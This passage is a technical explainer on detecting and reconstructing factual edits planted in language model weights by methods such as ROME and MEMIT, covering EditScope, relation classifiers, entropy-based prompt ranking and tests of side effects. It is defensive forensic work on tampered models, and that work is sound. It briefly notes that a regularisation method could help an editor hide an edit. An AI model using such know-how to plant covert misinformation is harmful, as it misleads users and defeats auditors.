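*Backward Lens* (2024) applies the lens to gradients, the corrections that ordinary fine-tuning would make to the weights. In one example, the researchers train GPT-2 XL to complete "Pikachu is a type of" with "music" instead of "Pokémon". At the prompt's last token, the gradient for the MLP's second matrix decodes into these two words, with "Pokémon" to be subtracted and "music" to be added. In a similar example with Llama 2 7B, the new answer "BBC" does not appear in the gradient where it is expected, although it does appear in other gradients from that model. These conditions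 favour the lens because the last token has a direct route to the output, whereas ROME's vector enters at the subject and has no such route.

Some other editing methods do produce updates that anyone can decode. *Output Vector Editing*, a 2026 method for stopping a model from reciting memorised text, changes the output vectors of selected neurons. As *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it computes the change to each vector from $U$ and the token $s$ that the editor wants to suppress or promote. The change is the vector $z$ that minimises $\|Uz - \delta e_s\|^2$, where $\delta$ is the desired change in the token's score and $e_s$ is a vector with 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Solving this gives

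$$z = \delta\,(U^{\top}U)^{-1}u_s,$$

where $u_s$ is the token's row of $U$ written as a column. An investigator who multiplies $z$ by $U^{\top}U$ gets a multiple of $u_s$ and can look up the token. The correction resembles the multiplication by $C$ that recovers a subject's key. ROME's value has no formula of this kind that an investigator could invert, because it comes out of a search.

An investigator could instead learn from examples what the value changes for different answers look like. *Gender Vectors in ROME's Latent Space*, a forum post, tries this for a simple case with only two answers. The post used ROME to flip the gender that GPT-J associates with each of 500 female and 500 male names, and recorded the value changes. A linear classifier trained on 70 per cent of these changes separated the male-to-female edits from the female-to-male edits in the remaining 30 per cent without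 error.

The classifier might have got its perfect score by recognising what the edit removed instead of what it added, because the value change is the new value minus the old one and all the male-to-female edits started from male names. But the author also built a vector that the classifier would label female-to-male and added it to the model's weights as the value change for names outside the test set. This turned female names male, and subtracting it turned male names female, with one unexplained failure for "Sabrina", so the direction does affect the model's answer. The author suspected that gender was an unusually easy example and found some other concepts harder to interpret.

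When a column's subject is unknown, the post suggests adding the column, with each sign and at several lengths, to the MLP's output at the last token of some unrelated subject, and then asking a range of questions. An answer that keeps appearing under one of the signs would be a good candidate for the new answer. This method uses the model's own later layers to decode the vector, so it avoids the main weakness of the logit lens. It would still need testing on edits whose answers are known.

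### EditScope

All of this assumes that the investigator can isolate the update. Youssef and colleagues tackle the harder case, in which the investigator has $W'$ but can't subtract $W$ from it. Their method, EditScope, trains part of the model to produce the new answer when someone inserts an edited matrix. The procedure is:

1. Make many practice edits, each in a separate copy of the model, and keep the edited matrix $W'_i$ and the new answer $o'_i$ from each.
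2. Add five new tokens to the vocabulary, with random vectors. These tokens, $t_1$ to $t_5$, are the only text the model ever receives, and they stay the same throughout.
3. Put one of the practice matrices in the place of the original matrix, run the model on the five tokens, and compare its prediction with the new answer for that edit.
4. Adjust the weights of one layer to make the right answer more probable, without touching the edited matrix. Repeat with the other practice matrices.
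5. Insert the suspect matrix and read off the prediction.

For answers of one token, training minimises the average of

$$-\log P_{\theta,\,W'_i}\big[\,o'_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_5\,\big]$$

over the practice edits, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights outside the edited matrix. In ordinary training, the text varies and the weights are what the model learns. Here the text is constant and meaningless, and the matrices play the part of the data. The prediction can differ from one case to the next only because the inserted matrix differs, so a correct answer must come from the matrix.

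Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 successful CounterFact edits from 20 relations and used another 100 to decide when to stop training. They tested the trained model on 300 further edits from the same relations and on 330 edits from 11 relations not in the training set. In the main experiment, they trained the attention weights and the first MLP matrix of the layer that contains the edited matrix. The table gives the share of edits for which the model produced the right answer, averaged over five runs.

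| Model | ROME, seen relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, seen relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 94.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

These results are strong, given that CounterFact has 749 possible answers. The small gap between seen and unseen relations shows that the method did not only memorise which relation goes with which answer.

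It is less certain that EditScope can name an answer that never occurred in training. Several CounterFact relations share answers. The answer is a language for a person's mother tongue, a country's official language and the language of a film, and it is usually a city for birthplaces, places of death and places of work. If one of these relations was in the unseen group and another with the same type of answer was in training, the unseen relation's answers would often have appeared in training.

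Accuracy for ROME edits dropped only slightly on a second dataset, which Youssef and colleagues built from YAGO 4.5, a large public knowledge base. The dataset has 15 relations, such as the founder of a hotel chain, the developer of a video game and the river that another river flows into. Its answers include "Toby Neugebauer" and "High Voltage Software", which are longer and more varied than most in CounterFact. The paper attributes the drop to the longer answers.

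Accuracy depends heavily on which layer is trained. With ROME edits to CounterFact facts, it reached about 99 per cent in the GPT models and more than 97 per cent in Llama 3 when the trained layer was the edited layer or an earlier one. Accuracy was lower when the trained layer came after the edited one, and it fell further as the distance between them grew.

### Results for other editing methods

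EditScope also works for some methods that change several matrices at once. For these, Youssef and colleagues inserted all the altered matrices together and trained the layer just before the first of them.

| Editing method | Model | Seen relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
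| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The results for MEMIT on unseen relations varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points on Qwen2.5 and nearly 10 on Mistral. Youssef and colleagues think better training settings might improve the Mistral results. Such changes seem unlikely to help with AlphaEdit, where the method fails almost completely on both models.

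The practice edits and test edits came from the same method each time, so this table isn't evidence that one trained decoder can handle several methods. The published results don't show how well a decoder trained on ROME edits works on a MEMIT edit.

### Why a meaningless input brings out the answer

An edit is supposed to take effect only for its subject, so it is surprising that five random tokens lead to "Rome". Youssef and colleagues explain their high accuracy mainly by overfitting: the edited model gives the new answer far too high a probability. They say their method fails with AlphaEdit because AlphaEdit avoids this overfitting.

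The evidence on overfitting comes from Zhang and colleagues, who built a benchmark called EVOKE to measure it. They asked edited models several kinds of question for which the new answer is always wrong. Some questions concern the same subject but a different relation, and others the same relation but a different subject. Multi-hop questions depend on the edited fact without asking for it directly, such as "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" after the edit about Steve Jobs. These are the average probabilities that GPT-J gave to the new answer:

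| Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, other relation | 0.6% | 54.2% | 33.5% | 12.1% |
| Other subject, same relation | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 13.3% |
| Multi-hop | 0.3% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 3.9% |

The first and third rows show that overfitting after a ROME edit is severe. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to editing methods training the model on a single direct link between a prompt and an answer, so that it learns to produce "Steve Jobs" whenever "Microsoft" appears.

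But these figures don't fully support the explanation for EditScope. ROME's overfitting is strong when the subject is in the prompt and slight when only the relation is, and EditScope's five tokens contain neither. MEND also overfits much less than ROME on questions about the subject, yet EditScope is at least as accurate for MEND edits. (The comparison isn't quite fair to the explanation, because many of the MEND edits that Zhang and colleagues tested failed on rewordings, while EditScope's tests used only successful edits.)

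The update formula suggests more specifically how training could work. Each of the five tokens enters the edited matrix as some key $k$, and practice edit $i$ adds its value change $r_i$ multiplied by $\alpha_i(k)$, the match between the key and the edit. The rest of the output is the same for every practice edit, so the outputs differ only in this addition. Training could therefore succeed by finding a key that matches many edits at once, whatever their subjects. Such a key need not belong to any real subject. In the worked example, the key $(0, 2, 0)$ isn't the subject's, but the update turns it into $(0, 4)$, the full value change. The later layers, which training didn't alter, could then turn the value change into an answer much as they do for a normal prompt.

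This would also help to explain why the layer matters. Training the edited layer or an earlier one can change the key, but training a later layer can't, so the match depends on which random tokens were chosen. AlphaEdit's failure also fits, because the row of its update lies in directions that ordinary keys hardly use, and the five tokens would trigger it only if training pushed their keys into those directions. MEND fits too, since its edits, which EditScope reads best, leak most to other subjects in the second row of the table.

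None of this is proven, but researchers could test it easily by measuring $\alpha_i(k)$ for the trained model's keys. They could also run EditScope on edits that overfit less. Zhang and colleagues developed an addition to ROME that keeps the edited model close to an unedited model given the new fact in its prompt. In GPT-J, this cut the new answer's probability on other questions about the subject from 54 to 10 per cent, and the model still preferred the new answer on every edited prompt. EditScope should do worse on these edits if it depends on overfitting, but it may do about as well if it depends on finding a key that matches many edits, because the addition changes the value and leaves ROME's key alone. This matters in practice because an editor could use the same addition to hide an edit.

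### What the investigator has to supply

EditScope is difficult to use mainly because its training set requires the original matrix. The trained decoder takes only the suspect model's $W'$ as input, but each practice matrix is $W$ plus an update. An investigator without $W$ could add the practice edits to $W'$ instead. Every training example would then contain the same suspect edit regardless of the right answer, so the decoder would probably learn to ignore it. It might be better to remove the suspect edit approximately and then add the practice edits to the repaired matrix. The published experiments don't cover either approach.

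If the edited model is a copy of a public one, the investigator can download $W$ and subtract it from the edited weights. EditScope is still useful because it names the new answer without a list of candidate subjects, so it can help when the search for the subject has failed. A hosting site that receives many edited copies of the same model could also train one decoder and run it on all of them.

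ROME takes about two seconds per edit on GPT-2 XL, so the 700 practice edits for training and validation would take less than half an hour. Each rank-one update can be stored as just two vectors.

The editing method and the layer are harder to establish. The investigator can find the layer by subtraction, or from the structure of the weights if the edit is conspicuous enough. They may have to guess the method, in which case they would train one decoder for each plausible method and check whether the answers agree. They also need to be sure that the matrix was edited. The decoder was trained only on edited matrices, so it never learned to report that a matrix is clean and will output some word for an unedited one too. A sensible control is to first run it on the original matrix and a few fresh practice edits. If it outputs "Rome" for the original matrix, the same output for the suspect matrix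 is very weak evidence that "Rome" is the new answer.

A decoder's answer is also weaker evidence than a recovered key. When a subject's key matches the row of an update, the investigator can check the match against ROME's formula. EditScope offers no such check, because its accuracy shows only that the edited matrix contains enough information to name the answer, not how the edited model uses that information. The investigator should therefore look for a question that the suspect model wrongly answers with "Rome". Knowing the answer makes that search much smaller, but the edit could have moved any of a great many people, companies or buildings to Rome. Youssef and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the relation from the edited weights, which would narrow the search further.

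## How to recover the relation and assemble the whole fact

An investigator who has found the subject and the new answer knows, for example, that the edit linked the Eiffel Tower to Rome, but not by which relation. The editor may have written that the tower stands in Rome, that its architect was born there, or that the city owns it.

The relation is the hardest part of the fact to recover because ROME's formula has no factor for it. The row of the update comes from the subject's key, and the relation affects the column only through the prompt on which ROME optimises $v_*$. Meng and colleagues describe the optimised $v_*$ as representing the property $(r, o')$, the relation and the answer together, and the formula does not separate the two. If two edits share a subject and an answer, their rows are the same, and their columns differ only if the optimisations produce different $v_*$ vectors.

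The searches may well end at similar vectors, because a vector that produces "Rome" after almost any question about the tower could achieve as low a ROME loss as one that affects only its location. Edited models tend to overfit in this way. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the example completion "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York". An investigator looking for a single changed relation may therefore find that several changed.

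### Predicting the relation from the edited matrix

Youssef and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the relation from $W'$ alone. A matrix with millions of entries is too large for a simple classifier, so they first used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each matrix to 50 numbers. PCA finds the directions in which a set of examples differs most and keeps only each example's position along them.

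They fitted the PCA to at most 100 edited matrices, spread equally over the relations, and trained a logistic regression classifier on 50 edits per relation. They then tested it on 50 other edits per relation, and repeated the experiment five times with different random relations. PCA first subtracts the average matrix. Since every example is the same $W$ plus an update, this cancels $W$, and the classifier in effect works on the updates.

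| Number of relations | Chance | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 99.4% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 90.3% | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 56.7% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 72.9% | 68.1% | 33.4% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 64.9% | 57.2% | 26.6% |

All these scores are far above chance, so the edited matrix contains information correlated with the relation. But with 30 relations, the classifier is wrong about a third of the time for GPT-2 XL and nearly three-quarters of the time for Llama 3.

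The classifier may also be detecting the type of answer the edit inserted rather than the relation itself, which could be enough for it to do fairly well. About half of the 31 CounterFact relations in the study have a language, a country or a town as the answer, and all 31 fall into roughly 15 answer types. A classifier that identified the type perfectly and then picked at random among the relations sharing it would be right about half the time. With 30 relations, the classifier's scores on the two GPT models are not far above that.

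The results on the YAGO dataset fit this explanation. With 15 relations from each dataset, accuracy on YAGO was 92.3 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 74.3 per cent for Llama 3, compared with 76.2 and 44.1 per cent on CounterFact. The YAGO relations include an airport's code, the river that another river flows into and the parent group of a species, and their answers have little in common. A better test would use edits that give the same subject the same answer through different relations.

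Youssef and colleagues expect that keeping more than 50 numbers or using a stronger classifier would improve the results. This seems plausible, because they fitted the PCA to only about three matrices for each of the 30 relations. They also suggest concentrating on the relations an attacker would likely target. A shorter list raises accuracy but helps only if it includes the true relation.

The classifier and EditScope both work on $W'$, and Youssef and colleagues propose combining them. If EditScope gives "Rome" as the new answer, the investigator can discard relations whose answers are languages or occupations. The remaining relations, such as a person's place of birth, death and work, are probably the ones the classifier most often confuses. Even if both outputs are right, the investigator still doesn't know the subject. As with EditScope, the investigator needs the original matrix or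 a good substitute to make the training edits.

### Comparing how certain the two models are

An investigator who can run both versions of the model, and who knows the subject, has a more direct method. In the second stage of KSTER, Sun and colleagues put the subject into each prompt on a candidate list and measure how certain each version is about the next token. Their measure is the Shannon entropy

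$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\,\log P(t),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when every token is equally likely.

An edit should sharply reduce the entropy of the model's next-token prediction on the prompt that the editor used, because edited models give the new answer a much higher probability than they give facts learned in training. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports average probabilities of 98 to 99 per cent after edits with AlphaEdit or EMMET, a related method, and 49 per cent for facts that the unedited Llama 3 8B recalls. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prediction that puts 98 per cent on one token has an entropy of at most 0.31 (using natural logarithms), while one that puts 49 per cent on the answer has an entropy of at least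 0.69.

Sun and colleagues score each prompt by the drop in entropy relative to what is left after the edit:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{edited}}}{H_{\text{edited}} + \epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ only prevents division by zero. Without it the score equals $H_{\text{original}}/H_{\text{edited}} - 1$, so the method ranks prompts by the ratio of the two entropies.

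Suppose the vocabulary consists of Paris, Rome, London and Lyon, and the two models give these invented probabilities, in that order:

| Prompt | Original model | Edited model | Entropy before | Entropy after | Drop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 4.6 |
| The architect of the Eiffel Tower was born in | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.4 |

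Entropy drops more on the second prompt, because the original model spread its probability over many answers. Dividing the drop by the remaining entropy ranks the first prompt higher, because the edited model puts almost all its probability on one answer there. This ranking is right if the editor used the first prompt.

An investigator who already knows the subject, perhaps from a user's complaint, can do all of this without the weights, using only the next-token probabilities of the original and edited models.

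### How often the right prompt ranks near the top

For the main tests, Sun and colleagues built a list of 1,000 prompts from CounterFact, zsRE and other material. The list always contained the true prompt, and only an exact match in wording counted as a success. The table shows how often the true prompt ranked in the top 1, 5 and 20 after batches of 100 MEMIT edits. Picking at random would put it in the top 20 only 2 per cent of the time.

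| Model and dataset | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 47% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 32% | 61% | 83% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 33% | 57% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 8% | 29% | 55% |

For CounterFact, this reduces 1,000 possibilities to a list that a person can read. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower recall on zsRE to its questions, which have more complicated syntax than CounterFact's unfinished sentences.

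The evidence for ROME is much thinner, with only five single edits for each model and dataset. Across the three models, the true prompt ranked first for 7 of 15 CounterFact edits, in the top five for 10 and in the top 20 for all 15. For zsRE, the counts were 5, 7 and 12. These results resemble those for MEMIT, but even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in five.

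Requiring exact wording probably makes the method look worse than it is. "Was created in" and "that was created in" are different prompts but express the same relation, and an investigator would be content with either. Grouping the candidate prompts by relation and ranking the groups might help.

Sun and colleagues also used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns sentences into vectors, to measure how similar in meaning the top five candidates were to the true prompt. The similarity was 0.86 to 0.88 for the CounterFact batches in the table. The recall figures are more informative, because similarity barely changes with how often a method finds the exact prompt. In Llama 3, their method ranked the exact prompt first 51 per cent of the time and had a similarity of 0.88, while a simpler method ranked it first 35 per cent of the time and had a similarity of 0.87.

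That simpler method uses only the edited model and picks the prompt with the lowest entropy. On CounterFact, its top-1 recall was between 31 and 37 per cent, clearly worse than the full score's, but its top-20 recall was between 92 and 99 per cent, almost the same as the full score's. An investigator who knows the subject can therefore get a good shortlist without the original model. The original model is more important for finding the subject.

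A longer list does little harm on CounterFact. Sun and colleagues added 9,000 prompts written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and top-20 recall fell by at most two percentage points. They claim the same limit for all their settings, but recall fell further on zsRE, for example from 63 to 52 per cent in Qwen2.5.

### From the prompt to the original answer

Once the investigator has a subject and a prompt, they can read the new answer from the edited model and the old one from the original model. Sun and colleagues tested this full chain for the old answer. After batches of 100 MEMIT edits, the share of original answers they recovered was:

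| Model and dataset | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 35% | 64% | 78% |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 32% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 33% | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 28% | 47% | 62% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 7% | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 25% | 53% | 65% |

A success in the top 20 may still leave the investigator with 20 prompts that lead to many different answers, and with nothing to indicate which answer the editor replaced.

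On CounterFact, these figures are well below the recall for prompts, probably because the original model doesn't know every fact in the dataset, so even the right prompt can produce a wrong answer. On zsRE, by contrast, the top prompt recovered 25 per cent of the answers for Qwen2.5, although only 8 per cent of the top prompts were exactly right. Evidently, a differently worded prompt can lead to the same answer.

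Someone investigating planted misinformation cares more about the new answer, which the table doesn't cover. It should be easier to recover, because a model edited with ROME or MEMIT often gives it even when the prompt is wrong. There are also ways to recover the old answer from the edited model itself. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) recovers 80 per cent of original answers by adding learned vectors in front of the prompt, but that prompt must already contain the subject and the relation.

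### Why the true prompt sometimes ranks low

In Llama 3, the CounterFact prompts that the method misses rank either between 6th and 100th or between 700th and 1,000th, near the bottom of the list.

The moderate failures happen when an edit also makes the model more certain about related questions. Sun and colleagues give the example of the band Anaal Nathrakh, whose place of origin CounterFact changes from Birmingham to Philadelphia. The true prompt, "that was created in", ranked only 17th. Most of the top five were other prompts about places, such as where the band is headquartered or where it was developed. They conclude that the edited model treats the band as something with a location, like a company or a piece of software, and not specifically as a musical group.

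The ranking doesn't reveal what the editor typed in, but the edit did make the model more certain of its answers to the prompts ranked above the true one, so those prompts are also worth checking. If several high-ranking prompts are about places, that is good evidence that the edit concerned a place.

The severe failures occur when an edit raises the entropy. For the earlier prompt about the tower's city, an edit might only move the probabilities from 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 to 0.30, 0.40, 0.10, 0.20. Rome is now the most probable answer, so the edit has worked, but the entropy has risen from 0.94 to 1.28 and the score is −0.27. Any prompt that the edit left alone scores near zero and ranks higher.

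Sun and colleagues attribute these cases to a conflict between the edit and the key covariance $C$, which leaves the result too far from the new value to produce a confident prediction. This explanation fits MEMIT, which only approximates the new value. ROME matches it exactly, so these failures should be rarer after a ROME edit, unless the search for $v_*$ found a poor value. The 15 CounterFact edits with ROME are consistent with this but too few to confirm it.

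An investigator could guard against such cases by measuring how much the prediction changed in any direction, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Sun and colleagues use in their output-only search for subjects. If the investigator already knows the new answer from EditScope or a round of questions, they could instead rank prompts by how much its probability increased. In the example it rises from 0.10 to 0.40, which would stand out despite the higher entropy. Both alternatives would need testing.

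### One edit from start to finish

The following walk-through is an illustration, not a published experiment. Its weights and keys come from the worked example, and its probabilities come from the table of entropies.

1. **Subtract the weights.** $W' - W$ is zero everywhere except in one matrix, whose second row is $(1, 2, 0)$. This assumes that the investigator has the exact version the editor started from. If the publisher also fine-tuned the model, those changes contaminate the row and the column, and with them every later step.
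2. **Correct the row.** Multiplying by $C$ gives $(4, 2, 0)$. This assumes that the editor used ROME. After an AlphaEdit edit the corrected row would point in a wrong direction, but the search for a subject would still return a name.
3. **Find the subject.** The Eiffel Tower's key, $(2, 1, 0)$, has a cosine of 1.00 with the corrected row, and the next-best candidate has 0.89. This assumes that the tower is on the list. Without it, the candidate with the key $(1, 0, 0)$ would win, and the investigator would go on to question the models about the wrong subject.
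4. **Compute the value change.** Multiplying the update by the tower's key gives $(0, 4)$. With the wrong subject's key the result would be $(0, 1)$, which is too short but points the same way. An error in the subject therefore needn't spoil an attempt to decode the new answer from the column.
5. **Rank the prompts.** The prompt about the tower's city scores 4.6 and the one about its architect 1.4. This assumes that the list contains the true prompt or a similar one, and that the edit lowered the entropy. With the wrong subject, the two models would often answer almost alike and all the scores would be close to zero, so the investigator should look at the size of the top score as well as its rank.
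6. **Read off the answers.** The edited model completes the top prompt with "Rome" and the original model with "Paris". This assumes that the original model knew the fact. If it didn't, the investigator would record a wrong guess as the answer that the editor replaced.

The result is the edit (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris → Rome). In a real case, each step would give a ranked list of candidates, and the investigator should carry several forward, not just the first. If the top subject and the top prompt are each right half the time, independently, both are right only a quarter of the time.

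The investigator can then check the result by running ROME on the original model with the recovered subject, prompt and answer, and comparing the new update with the one they found. Comparing the rows checks the subject and the editing method, while comparing the columns checks the relation and the answer. Rerunning ROME with each of the 20 best prompts might therefore show which relation fits. For GPT-2 XL, this would take less than a minute.

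The updates won't match exactly, because ROME computes its keys and values with random prefixes and the editor may have changed the settings. The investigator should first run the same edit several times with different prefixes to see how much the column varies. If changing the relation moves the column no more than changing the prefixes does, the investigator can't tell from the column which relation the editor used. The investigator could then report that the edit linked the tower to Rome and list the relations that fit equally well.

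## How to measure which other answers changed

An investigator who has recovered the edit (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris → Rome) probably knows what the editor typed in, but the edit can change more or fewer answers than that sentence implies. For example, the model might also answer "Rome" when asked who designed the tower, or it might still place "the iron tower from the 1889 World's Fair" in Paris.

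### What the formula predicts

ROME's formula gives a first estimate of the reach before anyone runs a test prompt. The match $\alpha(k)$ between a key and the edit is the factor that scales the value change for that key:

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

In the worked example, the denominator is 2 and the value change is $(0, 4)$, which gives:

| Key $k$ | $k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$ | $\alpha(k)$ | Added to the output |
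|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1, 0)$, the subject | 2 | 1 | $(0, 4)$ |
| $(1, 2, 0)$ | 2.5 | 1.25 | $(0, 5)$ |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | $(0, 0)$ |
| $(1, -1, 0)$ | −0.5 | −0.25 | $(0, -1)$ |

The factor can be greater than 1, as it is for $(1, 2, 0)$, but it can also be zero or negative. It is zero for $(0, 0, 1)$, so the edit doesn't change the output, and negative for $(1, -1, 0)$, so the edit moves the output in the opposite direction.

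The formula also shows how strongly an edit affects ordinary text. If $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary keys, the average of $\alpha(k)^2$ over those keys is

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}\,C\,C^{-1}k_*}{(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)^2} = \frac{1}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The denominator is larger when the subject's key is unusual, so the edit disturbs ordinary text less. For a layer whose keys have $n$ entries, $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$ averages exactly $n$ over ordinary keys. In GPT-J, $n$ is 16,384. If the subject's key is about as unusual as an average token's, a typical unrelated token therefore receives about 1/128 of the value change. This estimate is rough, because ROME averages the subject's key over many prefixes, which probably makes the key less unusual and the fraction larger.

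The factor applies to every token in a prompt, not just the one before the answer. If "Tower" appears anywhere after "Eiffel", the matrix adds nearly the full value change there, and attention can carry it to any later position. If no token in the prompt has a key similar to the subject's, almost nothing changes. We should therefore expect the edit to affect prompts that name the tower more than prompts that refer to it in other words.

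The investigator can screen a large set of prompts by running each one up to the altered layer, computing $\Delta W\,k$ at every token and sorting the prompts by their largest result. This doesn't require $C$. The investigator still has to run the prompts at the top of the list in full, plus a random sample of the rest, to see whether the answers change.

### Five tests and the order to run them

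| Test | Sample prompt | Typical result after a ROME edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | To visit the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of | Rome |
| Similar subject | The Arc de Triomphe is in the city of | Usually still Paris |
| Subject in an unrelated context | I have a poster of the Eiffel Tower. Barack Obama was born in | Sometimes Rome |
| Reversed question | The most famous sight in Rome is the | Colosseum, as before |
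| Consequence | The official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is | Italian, French or something else |

The third column gives predictions based on the experiments below, not measurements on these prompts. Paraphrases come first because there is little point in testing the consequences of an edit that works only for one wording. If the original model is available, it should answer the same prompts, so that mistakes it already made aren't attributed to the edit.

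### Rewordings and similar subjects

When Meng and colleagues tested ROME edits on GPT-J, the share of reworded prompts for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one rose from 18.6 to 99.1 per cent. But the gap between the two probabilities was smaller on the reworded prompts, averaging 74.1 percentage points, compared with 99.4 on the edited prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the average gaps were 62.7 points on the reworded prompts and 97.9 on the edited ones.

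Other scoring rules give lower success rates. Yang and colleagues report that edits made with their corrected version of ROME nearly always worked on the original prompt, but on only 42 per cent of rewordings in GPT-2 XL and 50 per cent in GPT-J. The gap is probably so large because they count a success only if the model outputs the new answer. An investigator should therefore try a dozen wordings and record the full answers.

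ROME does fairly well at leaving similar subjects unchanged. After it was used to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The model still said that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in astronomy, a mistake it had also made before the edit. With MEND, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist.

CounterFact's similar subjects share the edited fact's old answer, such as other physicists or other sights in Paris. Their keys aren't necessarily the closest to the edited subject's key. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) chooses test facts by their similarity inside the unedited model. It takes the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer and computes the cosine between the edited fact's state and every other fact's. Its collection has 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects.

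Across 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact, this cosine correlated with how far the control fact's logits moved after the edit. With ROME, the rank correlation was 0.86 in GPT-J, 0.91 in GPT-2 XL and 0.80 in Llama 3 8B. It was lower, between 0.71 and 0.80, for changes in the log-probability of the control fact's original answer. In Llama 3, an older method that compares gradients reached only 0.39 for the logits and 0.31 for the log-probability.

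These correlations may be higher than an investigator would see in practice, because Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of changes. Most randomly chosen facts would hardly move, and small changes are harder to rank correctly. A large shift in the logits also need not change the answer. Still, the result supports testing the facts nearest to the recovered subject first, even if they seem unrelated to it. It would be useful to know whether $\alpha(k)$ predicts the changes better than the plain cosine, since $\alpha(k)$ accounts for which directions ordinary keys share.

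### Text that only mentions the subject

Standard tests of similar subjects leave the edited subject out of the prompt, so they miss changes triggered by its name. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) puts the edited statement before each test prompt. For example, after an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model is given "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer for Montesquieu is still French. The table shows how often the models ranked the right answer above the edited one.

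| Model | Plain prompt, unedited | Plain prompt, after ROME | Statement in front, unedited | Statement in front, after ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 75% | 72% | 46% | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78% | 76% | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-J | 83% | 79% | 63% | 33% |

The unedited models also do worse with the statement in front, perhaps because they tend to repeat a word they have just read. A fair comparison therefore tests the edited and unedited versions on the same prompts. The edit lowers GPT-J's score by 4 points on plain prompts and by 30 points when the statement comes first. An investigator could largely avoid the repetition problem by mentioning the subject without the new answer, as in the sample prompt about the poster.

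Comparing only the old and new answers can miss changes too. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' full next-token probabilities. In GPT-2 XL, the divergence was about 22 times as large when the edited statement came before the prompt as when the prompt appeared alone.

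Ordinary questions about the edited subject are just as important. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested facts that an edit should leave alone, such as who a person's mother is after an edit to their siblings. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. After ROME edits to well-known subjects in LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, only 20.6 per cent of the answers were still correct. When they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, 78.0 per cent were correct. ROME's side effect here is much larger than the plain tests of similar subjects suggest, and it is consistent with the overfitting that makes edited models repeat the new answer.

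All these models date from 2023 or earlier. In 2026, Mao and colleagues reported low locality scores for Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, which suggests that side effects remain common in somewhat newer models. But those scores don't show how much of the damage comes from merely mentioning the subject.

### Reversed questions, descriptions and other names

The factor $\alpha(k)$ explains why a ROME edit works only from the subject to the answer. A prompt asking for Rome's most famous sight contains no token whose key resembles the Eiffel Tower's, so the model still answers "Colosseum".

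A failed reversal isn't evidence against an edit. An investigator who tests only "The most famous sight in Rome is the" would wrongly conclude that nobody had edited the tower's location.

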